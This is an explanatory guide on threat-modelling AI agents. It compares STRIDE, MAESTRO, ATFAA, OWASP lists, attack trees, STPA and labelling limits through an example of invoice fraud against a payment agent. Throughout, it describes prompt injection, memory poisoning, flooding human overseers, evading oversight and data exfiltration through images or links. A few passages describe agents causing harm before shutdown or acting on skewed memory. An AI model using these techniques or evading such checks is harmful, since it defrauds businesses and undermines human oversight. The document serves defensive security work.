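They then tested two of the ten threats. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second. The time between updates to the agent's dashboard rose from the usual 7–8 seconds to more than 13. For knowledge-base poisoning, they added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that it was in a dangerous environment and recorded traffic for much longer each time it detected something unusual. The resulting files were so large that they slowed down detection and used up memory and processing power, so poisoning the knowledge base had also caused resource exhaustion.

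That second result is hard to reconcile with the risk scores. Zambare and colleagues had given knowledge-base poisoning the lowest mark for exploitability, but after the test they described it as an attack that takes little effort. Changing that one mark to the highest would have raised the threat's score from 9 to 27 and moved it from the bottom of the ranking to a tie for first place. The low mark may still be right, because the researchers edited the file by hand and did not show how an outsider would reach it.

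The layers were also harder to apply than they look. One table in the paper puts manipulation of the agent's memory in the layer for foundation models, while another puts it in the layer for agent frameworks. Four of the ten threats change layers between the tables. This matters if a company gives each layer to a different team, since each team may assume another is protecting memory.

The study shows that people can use MAESTRO to organise a threat model of a real agent and that two of the listed threats work, but not that MAESTRO reveals more than STRIDE does. Zambare and colleagues didn't try STRIDE on the same agent, and an analyst using it would have classed their two attacks as denial of service and tampering with a data store. They ran everything on a single machine, so the tests provide no evidence about attacks that spread between agents on different machines.

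### ATFAA and SHIELD

Another paper called *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) organises threats by what an agent can do that ordinary software can't. Analysts using its Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA) ask how somebody could turn the agent's reasoning, memory, actions, identity or human oversight against its owners. The framework lists nine threats and comes with a set of six defences called SHIELD.

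| ATFAA threat | STRIDE category in the paper | SHIELD defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the agent's reasoning | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| Corrupting its goals, suddenly or gradually | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| Poisoning its memory, including belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure | Integrity verification |
| Causing unauthorised actions | Elevation of privilege | Segmentation, escalation control |
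| Using up its computing resources | Denial of service | Segmentation |
| Faking an identity | Spoofing | Segmentation, integrity verification, escalation control |
| Exploiting people's trust in the agent | Spoofing | Decentralised oversight |
| Flooding its overseers with work | Denial of service | Decentralised oversight |
| Evading or confusing oversight | Repudiation | Heuristic monitoring, logging immutability |

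Two of these threats are especially useful additions to STRIDE's general categories. In a *belief loop*, the agent treats its own earlier mistake as evidence. Suppose a false account number gets into the memory of the wholesaler's agent, and the agent pays that account and saves a note that the payment went through. In May it finds two notes that agree about the account, although the second exists only because of the first.

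Flooding the overseers would also work against the wholesaler. On a busy Friday, a criminal could send 40 invoices for slightly more than £5,000, each of which needs a clerk's approval. If the clerk stops reading carefully after the first 20, the approval step won't protect the wholesaler from the rest.

The SHIELD defences are mostly familiar security measures. Segmentation keeps components apart, escalation control restricts and rechecks permissions, and heuristic monitoring looks for unusual behaviour. Logging immutability means nobody can alter the records, and decentralised oversight shares approvals among several people or systems.

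Integrity verification, the defence against memory poisoning, uses cryptographic checks to detect unauthorised changes to stored data. These would catch someone who edited the memory file directly, as Zambare and colleagues did. In the invoice fraud, however, the agent saves the false note itself through the normal route. The note passes every check because the checks establish only that it hasn't changed since it was saved, not that it was true.

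ATFAA is also partly a digest of known threats, because Narajala and Narayan drew on published research and earlier lists, including MAESTRO and OWASP's. They also held brainstorming exercises to look for undocumented attacks, and seven security and AI specialists reviewed the results. They acknowledge that the work is mainly theoretical and that they did no extensive testing on live systems. Their risk ratings are of limited help in setting priorities, because seven of the nine threats have a likelihood rating of high or very high. Nguyen and colleagues judge the framework's defences strongest for infrastructure and trust boundaries, and its coverage weakest inside the model and in what users see on screen.

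### OWASP's threat lists

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, avoids following any one method, on the grounds that formal methods can put off newcomers who need to understand a new technology quickly. The guide starts from a diagram of a typical agent and explains which threats arise at each part. An analyst can compare her own diagram with this one to see which threats apply.

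The list has 15 core threats, from memory poisoning (T1) to the manipulation of people who trust the agent (T15). It gives more concrete examples than STRIDE of how agents go wrong. The guide warns, for instance, that an agent may combine tools in a way that defeats the restrictions on each. The wholesaler's agent is allowed to look up any supplier's prices and to email any supplier. Both permissions are reasonable, but a supplier might get the agent to look up a rival's prices and include them in a reply.

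OWASP leaves general threats to websites, APIs and language models out of its agent list because its other guides cover them. A company that used only the agent list could miss an ordinary flaw in the approval screen.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same threats to systems of several agents. Its users also ask what changes when agents coordinate, which adds threats such as false messages between agents. An independent playbook based on the guide combines it with MAESTRO. The playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* adds 32 threats, sorted by layer, to the original 15. One of its *Case Studies* covers an agent that processes expense claims and is a good model for the wholesaler. The case studies describe plausible attacks on common designs, not real incidents.

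Other parts of OWASP's work are closer to an attack catalogue. OWASP (2025) introduced its ten main risks for agents as a response to "the story incidents tell", and updated its list of core threats to match. The lists therefore mix attacks that have happened with attacks experts expect.

A threat can also appear on a list without anyone having tested it. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and then examined 22 that had tested attacks and released code, data or other materials. Most of that testing concerned prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Much less of it covered attacks that unfold over a long time, or that involve many agents or the people who work with them. An analyst should treat list entries for these less-tested attacks as suggestions to check against her own design.

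### Is STRIDE inadequate for agents?

Zambare and colleagues call STRIDE inadequate because it treats a system's structure as fixed and can't model an agent's changing behaviour. Huang similarly argues that STRIDE doesn't properly handle problems such as data poisoning, unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents.

Some of these are problems with the diagram. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, and an analyst will find it if her diagram includes the poisoned data. She will also find many of the threats between agents if she draws the messages, as the table for the wholesaler shows. She can draw the model, the memory and the messages as separate elements, and also treat the agent as an outside actor when she analyses each system it contacts. This addresses an objection from Bishop Fox, a security company, which argues that STRIDE breaks down because an agent can be a process,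 a data store, a data flow and an outside actor all at once.

Narajala and Narayan provide further evidence against the claim, although they argue that agents need a new approach to security. They assigned a STRIDE category to each of their nine threats and used all six categories, but some of the labels fit loosely.

STRIDE has a gap where there is no attacker. When the agent splits the £9,000 bill in two, it uses its own identity, changes no records without permission, and leaves a clear trail. An analyst could call this elevation of privilege, since the agent has escaped a limit, but each payment was within its authority, so a permissions check would find nothing wrong. Huang's "goal misalignment" and OWASP's "rogue agents" describe this behaviour much better. The analyst can fill the gap with a seventh question: what harm could this component do if it worked as designed and nobody attacked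 it?

STRIDE also lists each threat under one component, so it would separate the false note in the invoice fraud from the wrong payment. It should therefore supplement the list of paths, not replace it.

The best argument for the newer methods is that people can overlook a threat even when a STRIDE category covers it. Narajala and Narayan place a clerk with too many approvals under denial of service, and the example fits, but few people would think of it from the category name alone. Examples from other agents make such threats easier to notice. This is a good reason to use the newer lists alongside STRIDE rather than in place of it.

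### How many threats people find

Researchers usually judge a threat-modelling method by its *precision*, the share of reported threats that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of the system's actual threats that it finds. If a system has 40 threats and an analyst reports ten, eight of them correct, the precision is 80 per cent and the recall is 20 per cent.

Scandariato and colleagues measured both for STRIDE with 57 master's students in computer science. The students worked in teams on an online publishing system for newspapers. In the third year of the study, they first added login and access controls to the system, which made it more complex.

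| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats per hour, excluding the time to document them | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of what the students reported was right, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats. This happened even though every diagram in the first two years was correct, so a correct diagram doesn't guarantee a complete list of threats. Spending longer didn't reliably help either. At 1.8 threats an hour, finding the 12 in the table for the wholesaler would take nearly seven hours.

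The teams' results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the first ten teams found less than 40 per cent of the threats. One found 53 out of 55, working from the smallest diagram, which had seven elements. The students didn't find STRIDE difficult, and Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the students didn't realise how many threats they were missing.

These figures reveal less about unrecorded attacks than they seem to, because of how the researchers marked the answers. They took the threats in Microsoft's threat trees, removed those that didn't apply, and counted each remaining one as missed if a team gave no example of it. A reported threat counted as correct only if it clearly matched an item in the trees. A team that reported a new attack would therefore have lowered its precision without raising its recall. The researchers needed a fixed answer key, and this was a sensible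 one, but a recall of 36 per cent mainly shows how much of a checklist the students covered. The study doesn't show whether STRIDE helps people think of attacks that aren't on the checklist.

The study does contain some practical lessons. When Scandariato and colleagues looked at the two categories with the most missed threats, they found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. This suggests that people should work separately and then combine their lists. If each person finds 36 per cent of the threats, and what one finds is independent of what another finds, the share that *n* people find between them is:

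**1 − 0.64ⁿ**

Two people would find 59 per cent and three would find 74. Colleagues tend to miss the same things, so the real gain is probably smaller, but adding a second person may well uncover more than giving the first person a second day.

Many of the students' mistakes, such as reporting threats to logs that didn't exist, came from misreading the assumptions about the system. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) notes that analysts usually leave their assumptions unstated. The wholesaler's analyst should record her reason for rejecting each threat, as she did for the paths she crossed out.

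There is less evidence on how methods compare. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and colleagues (2022) repeated an experiment that compared analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction, because earlier experiments had been inconclusive and had left practitioners with little basis for choosing a technique. The papers on methods made for agents don't add this evidence. Huang presents no experiment, and neither Narajala and Narayan nor Zambare and colleagues compare their results with those of people using STRIDE on the same system. Researchers could settle the matter by planting flaws in a working agent, including some that no existing list covers, and having different groups look for them using different methods.

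### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can fill in a STRIDE table in a minute or two, and some threat-modelling playbooks now double as instructions for a coding agent to guide the analyst through the steps. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a tool they built that automates MAESTRO as part of software testing and release. Automation is attractive because a team could get a new threat model whenever it changes the agent, instead of relying on last year's.

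Automatically generated threat lists have disappointed people before. When Scandariato and colleagues began their study, Microsoft had a prototype that generated a very long list of threats from a diagram, and the user then had to prune the list. The tool that replaced it dropped this feature and only matched diagram elements to threat categories. Language models write more readable threats, but people still have to prune them. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, had a model draft a list, and review cut it to about a ninth of its original length. The review doesn't show how many threats the model missed.

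A draft could still save time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model drafts 150 threats for the accounts-payable agent, a third of them are correct, and the analyst needs three minutes to judge each one. She would spend seven and a half hours and end up with 50 correct threats, or one every nine minutes, compared with one every 33 minutes for the students. The saving depends on her recognising an incorrect threat in three minutes, which is hardest when the description is fluent and the attack is impossible for a reason specific to her system.

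The draft's omissions are the larger worry. A language model is trained on published text, so it will probably suggest well-known attacks more readily than one that depends on the wholesaler's limit of five notes. It also has only the information the analyst gives it, so if her diagram shows memory as an ordinary database, the model may treat it as one. She should make her own list first, because if she starts with the draft, she may well stop looking for threats once it looks complete. She should then give the model the full diagram, including the rules for recalling notes, and ask about one component and one category at a time.

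### Choosing a method

With so little comparative evidence, the choice depends mostly on how much time a company has and what its people know.

| Time | People | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | A developer with no security training | OWASP's 15 core threats, each turned into a question about the company's own diagram |
| One day | One analyst who knows the system | STRIDE on the memory, the messages between agents and anything that can spend money, followed by OWASP's list |
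| One week | Two or more analysts and whoever runs the servers | Separate STRIDE analyses, then a combined list, then MAESTRO's layers to find missing components |

The seventh question, about harm without an attacker, takes only a few extra minutes in all three cases. A company whose staff approve many of an agent's actions should also consider ATFAA's threats to oversight. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) is a guide to choosing defences afterwards, and is more recent than any of these lists.

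The wholesaler's only analyst has one day. She could spend the morning on STRIDE, then an hour with the clerk who approves payments, and the afternoon on OWASP's list. The clerk doesn't need to know STRIDE to describe working habits that a diagram of the software would not show. On the last Friday of the month, the clerk approves 30 payments before lunch without opening the invoices.

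## Working backwards from harm

An analyst can also start from an outcome that the wholesaler couldn't accept, such as a payment to a criminal, and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. This shows when a detail matters. The clerk approves 30 payments every Friday without opening the invoices, which is usually harmless but loses the company money when an invoice is false and nothing else catches it.

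Attack trees from computer security and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from safety engineering are established methods that work this way. Both are older than AI agents.

### An attack tree for a stolen payment

An *attack tree* has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. Under an *OR* node, any one method is enough, so a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Under an *AND* node, the attacker needs every step, so a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers during it.

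A tree for the accounts-payable agent might look like this:

- Money goes to the attacker's account (OR)
  - Path A: the false account number comes from memory (AND)
    - False bank details enter memory by any route: 0.3
    - The agent recalls them when it pays a bill: 0.5
    - No check stops the payment: 0.4
  - Path B: the false account number comes from anywhere else (AND)
    - A false number reaches the payment without passing through memory: 0.1
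    - No check stops the payment: 0.2

The numbers are invented. Each is the probability that a condition holds when one criminal makes one serious attempt. The main check is a clerk who compares some account numbers with the company's supplier records. Path B is more likely to fail at this stage because the agent's notes still contain the correct number, which gives the company a second chance to notice.

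If the conditions are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities under an AND node. For the OR node, she works out the chance that both paths fail and subtracts it from 1.

- Path A: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06
- Path B: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- Either path: 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 ≈ **0.079**

The same tree can carry costs instead of probabilities. An OR node then costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person well enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead.

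Defending agents involves the same difficulty. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) built attack trees for a developer who uses OpenClaw to run a small booking business. To steal customer records, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. Isolating the agent's commands from the network blocked one way out, but the agent could still send an email or put the data in the web address of an image. The risk stayed at 9, the highest score on their scale, and fell to 3 only with further controls on who could receive emails and what links could contain.

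The analyst can also use a tree to find the *minimal sets*, which are groups of conditions that together cause the harm but would not if any one were removed. The wholesaler's tree has two, one for each path, and the company can prevent the harm by making at least one condition in every set impossible. Looking for small sets can uncover a weakness that is not apparent from the probabilities. For example, a malicious update to the payment tool could replace the account number after all the checks are complete. That single event satisfies both conditions in path B, so it is a minimal set on its own.

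### When conditions share a cause

The multiplication above is valid only if the conditions are independent, and in real companies they often aren't. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier records update each night from the agent's notes. A false number in memory is then in the records by morning, and the clerk finds a match despite checking as carefully as before. The third condition in path A is now certain whenever the first is true. Path A rises from 0.06 to 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15, and the chance that either path succeeds rises from 8 per cent to 17.

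An analyst who doesn't know how conditions are related can still work out limits on the chance that they all hold. That chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition. For path A it could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.3, and the upper limit is five times the product of the conditions' probabilities. OR nodes are much less sensitive to dependence. If the two path probabilities are right, the chance that at least one path succeeds must lie between 0.06 and 0.08. An analyst with limited time to study dependence should therefore spend it on the AND nodes.

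Methods for AI agents handle this differently. *ATAG* (2025), which draws attack graphs for multi-agent applications, multiplies the risk scores along each path. Van hamme and colleagues use ratings of low, moderate and high, and give a scenario the rating of its least likely requirement. This is safer when requirements may share a cause, because it matches the worst case for an AND node. But they also rate each OR node by its most likely branch alone, which they acknowledge may underestimate the risk from several moderate paths.

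Shared causes can also develop slowly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen at a company that uses its own AI agent to write code. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so the safeguards weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens. The same thing could easily happen at the wholesaler, though, because a busy month makes the clerk skip comparisons and the accounts manager want a higher approval limit.

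### Leaving a leaf open

The lowest items on a tree are its *leaves*. The first leaf in path A, "False bank details enter memory by any route", is deliberately vague. The analyst could list specific routes instead, such as an email, an attachment or a poisoned tool, but the tree would then cover only the routes she had thought of. The vague wording also covers routes that criminals have not yet invented, as long as they put false bank details in memory.

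An open leaf includes attacks that nobody has seen, so nobody can estimate its probability from past attacks. This makes 0.3 the least reliable number in the tree. The analyst can set it to 1 to see how much protection the later conditions give. The probability of path A becomes 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the total is about 22 per cent. That is roughly the wholesaler's risk if criminals can always poison the memory, and she can reduce it only by changing the conditions further along the path. A rule that made one of those conditions impossible would stop every route through memory, known or unknown.

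An open leaf doesn't help against an attack that bypasses it, so path B covers account numbers that come from anywhere other than memory. The two paths together cover every account number. The analyst can split any node this way, into a condition and its opposite, and the result is logically complete. The second half may be too vague to be much use, though, until she looks for examples.

In the textbook chapter *Attack Trees*, Shostack (2014) recommends asking at each node whether there is another way it could happen. One of his examples, a tree of workplace fraud from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, has several branches labelled "Other". Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else to extend, perhaps repeatedly over several months, and accepts that people may still forget an attack.

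### Losses, hazards and control

An attack tree includes only an attacker's actions, while STPA also covers accidents. Nancy Leveson of MIT based STPA on the idea that accidents in complex systems often happen while every part works as designed, because the parts send each other the wrong commands or act on bad information. The security version, STPA-Sec, uses similar steps. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), Young and Leveson designed it to control a system's vulnerabilities, since fixing one vulnerability may defeat several threats.

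The analyst first lists the *losses*, the outcomes that the company and the people it affects couldn't accept. One is that the wholesaler loses money it didn't owe. She then lists the *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if other circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that the system can pay an account without confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier.

Next she draws the *control structure*, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Suppose the wholesaler moves payments back into a payment sub-agent, as in its first design. The clerk instructs the main agent, which instructs the sub-agent, which instructs the bank. Each of these controllers has some way of deciding what to do and a *process model*, which is its current information about whatever it controls. The sub-agent's process model includes each supplier's account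 number.

An order is an *unsafe control action* if it leads to a hazard in a particular situation. STPA defines four types of unsafe control action, and the analyst checks the order "pay this invoice" against each of them.

| Type | Example for the payment sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Not giving the order causes a hazard | It leaves a genuine invoice unpaid, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| Giving the order causes a hazard | It pays an account that belongs to somebody other than the supplier |
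| The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | It pays £8,000 before the clerk has answered the approval request |
| The order stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps making a monthly payment after the contract ends |

Finally, she looks for *causal scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action or hazard could come about. Carlucci and colleagues use four questions from Leveson's co-author John Thomas to find them. The answers for the second row of the table might be as follows.

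1. **Could the sub-agent have the right information and still give the wrong order?** It has correct numbers for Harlow Paper and Harlow Packaging, and picks the wrong one.
2. **Could its information be false or late?** A criminal's invoice has put a false number in memory. Or a clerk corrected a number on Monday, and the sub-agent is still using Friday's copy.
3. **Could something alter a correct order on the way?** A malicious update to the payment tool replaces the account number.
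4. **Could a correct order have an unexpected result?** The bank pays the right account, but a criminal has taken over the supplier's online banking.

In the last two cases the sub-agent does nothing unsafe, but STPA includes them because the wholesaler has still lost its money. Two of the five causes involve no attacker, so the attack tree would have missed them.

The analyst can reverse the hazard to get a requirement that the sub-agent must not pay an account until something other than its own memory confirms that the account belongs to the supplier on the invoice. This deals with the first three causes but not the last two. Carlucci and colleagues therefore write two more requirements for each hazard, one for detecting and leaving the dangerous state, and one for recovering from any loss. For example, the wholesaler might compare the bank statement with the invoices every day, and have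 an agreed procedure for asking the bank to recall a payment.

STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions, which could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The wholesaler's system has about eight control actions, so the same ratios would give 32 unsafe control actions and 128 scenarios. At five minutes each, the scenarios alone would take nearly eleven hours. An analyst with one day could limit the analysis to the control actions that move money or change memory.

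### STPA on AI agents

Several groups have applied STPA to AI agents since 2025, and some of their most useful findings don't involve an attacker. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a simple agent that resolves calendar clashes. They listed the people it affects, including those who only receive its emails, and identified what each person values and could lose, such as privacy. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

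They then wrote rules that software outside the agent could enforce, such as a ban on emailing someone another person's private data. They checked the rules on a mathematical model of the system. The checking software soon found a sequence of steps that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none when the rules were applied. The software searched only sequences up to a fixed length, and the result depends on the private data being labelled correctly.

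Other findings concern controls that come too late or make matters worse. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic company that develops advanced AI, and found that a shutdown order could arrive after the agent had done the damage. The safety team might be waiting for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. Public documents from AI companies mention a delay of around 30 minutes between an agent finishing an interaction and a person reviewing it. A list of attacks on the shutdown command would miss this problem, because the command still works when it arrives.

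*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical example in which an intelligence agency uses AI to find bomb threats in online chats. The AI learns patterns that predict threats better than the agency's list of keywords. A supervisor notices that it has stopped flagging some of the keywords and forces it to go back to them, which makes the agency more likely to miss a bomb. The paper's framework doesn't yet cover systems with several AI agents.

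Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that has a language model draft an STPA analysis, then applied STPA to the tool itself. One hazard they found was that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the model's conclusions, which amounts to indirect prompt injection against the analyst. The tool creates a space for every combination of controller, order and type, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. This produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The requirement guards against skipped combinations, but the model also drafts the control structure, and the tool can't create a space for an order that the model left out.

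These studies show that STPA identifies plausible problems that a list of attacks would omit. None compares STPA with STRIDE on the same agent, and most of the problems are hypothetical. The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different people to draw different control structures from the same documents. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe auditing a government project that used STPA and disappointed its sponsor despite having a very talented team.

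### Are harms easier to list than attacks?

The main objection to both methods is that an analyst can work backwards only from a harm she has already imagined, and she may be unable to list every harm, just as she can't list every attack.

Defenders of these methods can reply that there are far fewer kinds of harm than kinds of attack. Van hamme and colleagues found seven things worth protecting in the OpenClaw system and asked what would happen if each became public, incorrect or unavailable. They derived nine harmful outcomes from those 21 questions. The review by Truong-Le and colleagues collected 284 separate attacks on agents, and researchers keep finding more. Harms also change more slowly. The fraud examiners' tree that Shostack reprinted in 2014 already had branches for bills from shell companies and for cheques with an altered payee. The invoice fraud has much the same result as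 an altered cheque, although its method would have made no sense to anybody in 2014.

The best evidence comes from a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, had a Blue team defend a swarm of surveillance drones run by an AI agent, while a Red team planned attacks with incomplete knowledge of the design. Both teams listed the same four losses (injury or death, damage to equipment, mission failure, and the release of sensitive information) and most of the same hazards, but Blue had not anticipated 11 of Red's 21 attacks. Blue had no defence against one of these, in which Red created ambiguous signals that a drone would automatically leave its route to investigate, drawing it away from the real intruder.

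This is only one exercise, and both teams used versions of the same method, which probably made their lists more alike. Some results were judgements about the design that nobody had yet tested on a drone. Checking whether Blue's defences stopped attacks that Blue had not foreseen would test the reply more directly. Eleven of the 21 attacks failed, but Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of those Blue had foreseen.

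Even in this exercise, Blue missed the hazard that a drone could become uncontrollable. Missing a hazard is worse than missing an attack, because the analyst also misses everything she would have found by working backwards from it.

Lists of harms are short partly because people write them in general terms. "The company loses money" covers an enormous number of events, but it is too broad to help the analyst decide where to look. "The agent pays a false account number from memory" is specific enough, but there are many more harms at that level of detail, and she could easily miss some. Much of the difficulty has moved from the top of the tree to its branches. This is still an improvement, since an open branch can cover attacks she hasn't thought of, but agreement on four broad losses doesn't show that the branches are complete.

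New abilities can also create new harms. For instance, the analyst's list of the agent's powers left out running up a computing bill, which nobody in an accounts department would have worried about when a clerk did the work. She should therefore review the losses as well as the attacks whenever the agent gets a new tool or sub-agent.

She is also likely to overlook harm to other people. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately listed losses from the AI developer's point of view, and note that society's list would be different. If a supplier's prices leak to a competitor, the supplier may suffer more than the wholesaler. Listing everyone affected before listing any losses, as Doshi and colleagues do, is a sensible remedy.

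The hardest harms to list are those with no single bad event. Suppose a paper supplier's emails keep mentioning its reliability, and the wholesaler's agent saves a note each time. When staff ask which supplier to use, the agent recommends that supplier slightly too often. The invoices are all genuine and the payments all go to the right account, but after a year the wholesaler has paid 3 per cent too much for paper.

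## Setting limits that hold against unknown attacks

If the accounts-payable agent could pay only accounts that a clerk had confirmed by phone, the invoice fraud would fail however the criminal worded the hidden text. Such a limit blocks every attack that needs the ability it takes away, just as removing a condition from an attack tree blocks every attack that depends on that condition.

A designer can check a limit by assuming that an attacker has already fooled the model. *Bounded Agents* describes a test that skips the deception and inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's sequence of actions, for 609 pairs of task and attack. The result then depends mostly on the software around the model, and hardly at all on how easily the model is fooled.

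### Why filters are not enough

Most companies try to detect hostile text instead. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95 per cent of attacks, but in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", calls that a failing grade in web security. He points out that an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, a criminal who sends 20 differently worded invoices has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

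The published evidence on safeguards is thin. In their review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le and colleagues also collected 452 safeguards and found 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairs. The review rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard dealt with the core of the attack and left little chance of success under the conditions tested.

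About 12 per cent of the tested pairs, or 5 per cent of all pairs, showed strong protection. The untested safeguards may also work well. The figures probably reflect how well filters work more than how well limits work, because 247 of the safeguards are meant to keep hostile content out, 141 to detect it, and only 48 to contain the damage once an attack has got through.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

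Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- a means of communicating externally that an attacker could use to steal the data

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Outside communication is easy to overlook, since an agent can leak data just by loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

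The accounts-payable agent has all three abilities. It reads strangers' emails, holds suppliers' prices and bank details, and sends email. But the trifecta is about stolen data, and the invoice fraud steals money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers both. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of the following properties within a session:

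- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session, without restarting from an empty context, must not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

The accounts-payable agent breaks this rule too, because nobody supervises its payments below £5,000. The wholesaler could remove [A] by accepting invoices only from senders it trusts, but a criminal may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. The wholesaler could remove [B], but an agent with no access to supplier records or the bank would be little use. Restricting [C] is more promising. The email assistant in Meta's example may write freely to trusted recipients but needs approval to write to anyone else. Similarly,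 the wholesaler could let its agent pay confirmed accounts freely and have it ask for approval before paying any others.

A limit that applies "within a session" can miss an attack if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads mail in one session and pays bills in another. The payment session opens no emails, so it seems to lack [A], but the false account number that the agent saved on 6 April is still in memory on 27 April. The analyst should therefore count memory as an untrustworthy input if outsiders' text can end up there.

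### When each agent passes and the pair fails

The wholesaler might try to satisfy the rule by dividing the work, as it did in its first design. The table applies the rule to that design and to the research sub-agent the wholesaler added later.

| | [A] Untrustworthy inputs | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Changes or communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sub-agent | Emails and invoices | The company's mailbox | None; it only returns a table | Passes |
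| Payment sub-agent | None, apparently | Bank key | Pays suppliers | Passes |
| Mail and payment sub-agents together | Emails and invoices | Mailbox and bank key | Pays suppliers | **Fails** |
| Research sub-agent | Web pages | None | Sends requests to websites | Passes |
| Research sub-agent and main agent together | Web pages, emails and invoices | Supplier notes and bank key | Pays, emails and sends web requests | **Fails** |

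Neither the mail sub-agent nor the payment sub-agent has all three properties, but an attacker who gets a false account number into the table passed between them can use all three.

Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the same weakness in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page that looked like a technical guide. The main agent collected passwords and code from the user's files, and a browser sub-agent sent them to a malicious site.

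The mistake in the table is the word "apparently". The payment sub-agent doesn't receive the emails themselves, but it receives a table that another model wrote after reading them. If the analyst counts anything derived from an outsider's text as untrustworthy, the payment sub-agent has all three properties and fails even when assessed alone. Tracing every table, note and report back to its origin by hand would take her far too long, but software can do it.

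### Carrying labels with the data

*Information-flow control* is a method from the 1970s in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide what a program may do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent planner from Microsoft that uses this method. For the wholesaler, it would work as follows.

1. Each tool labels the data it returns. Emails and attachments are untrusted. Account numbers that a clerk has confirmed are trusted.
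2. The software carries the labels through every operation. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. It is hard to tell which words in a context influenced a model, so after the model reads one invoice, everything it writes is untrusted.
3. Before a consequential action, the software checks the labels against a policy. A payment might require that both the decision to pay and the account number are trusted.
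4. If the check fails, the software blocks the action or asks a person.

In the invoice fraud, the agent reads the attachment on 6 April and saves a note, which the software labels as untrusted. On 27 April the agent recalls the note and tries to pay. The account number still has the untrusted label, so the software blocks the payment. The software doesn't look for hidden instructions, so it would also block a number that arrived by a method nobody has recorded, as long as the label was right.

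Labels can protect secrets as well. Costa and colleagues label a piece of data with the people who may read it, and when the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

**readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second**

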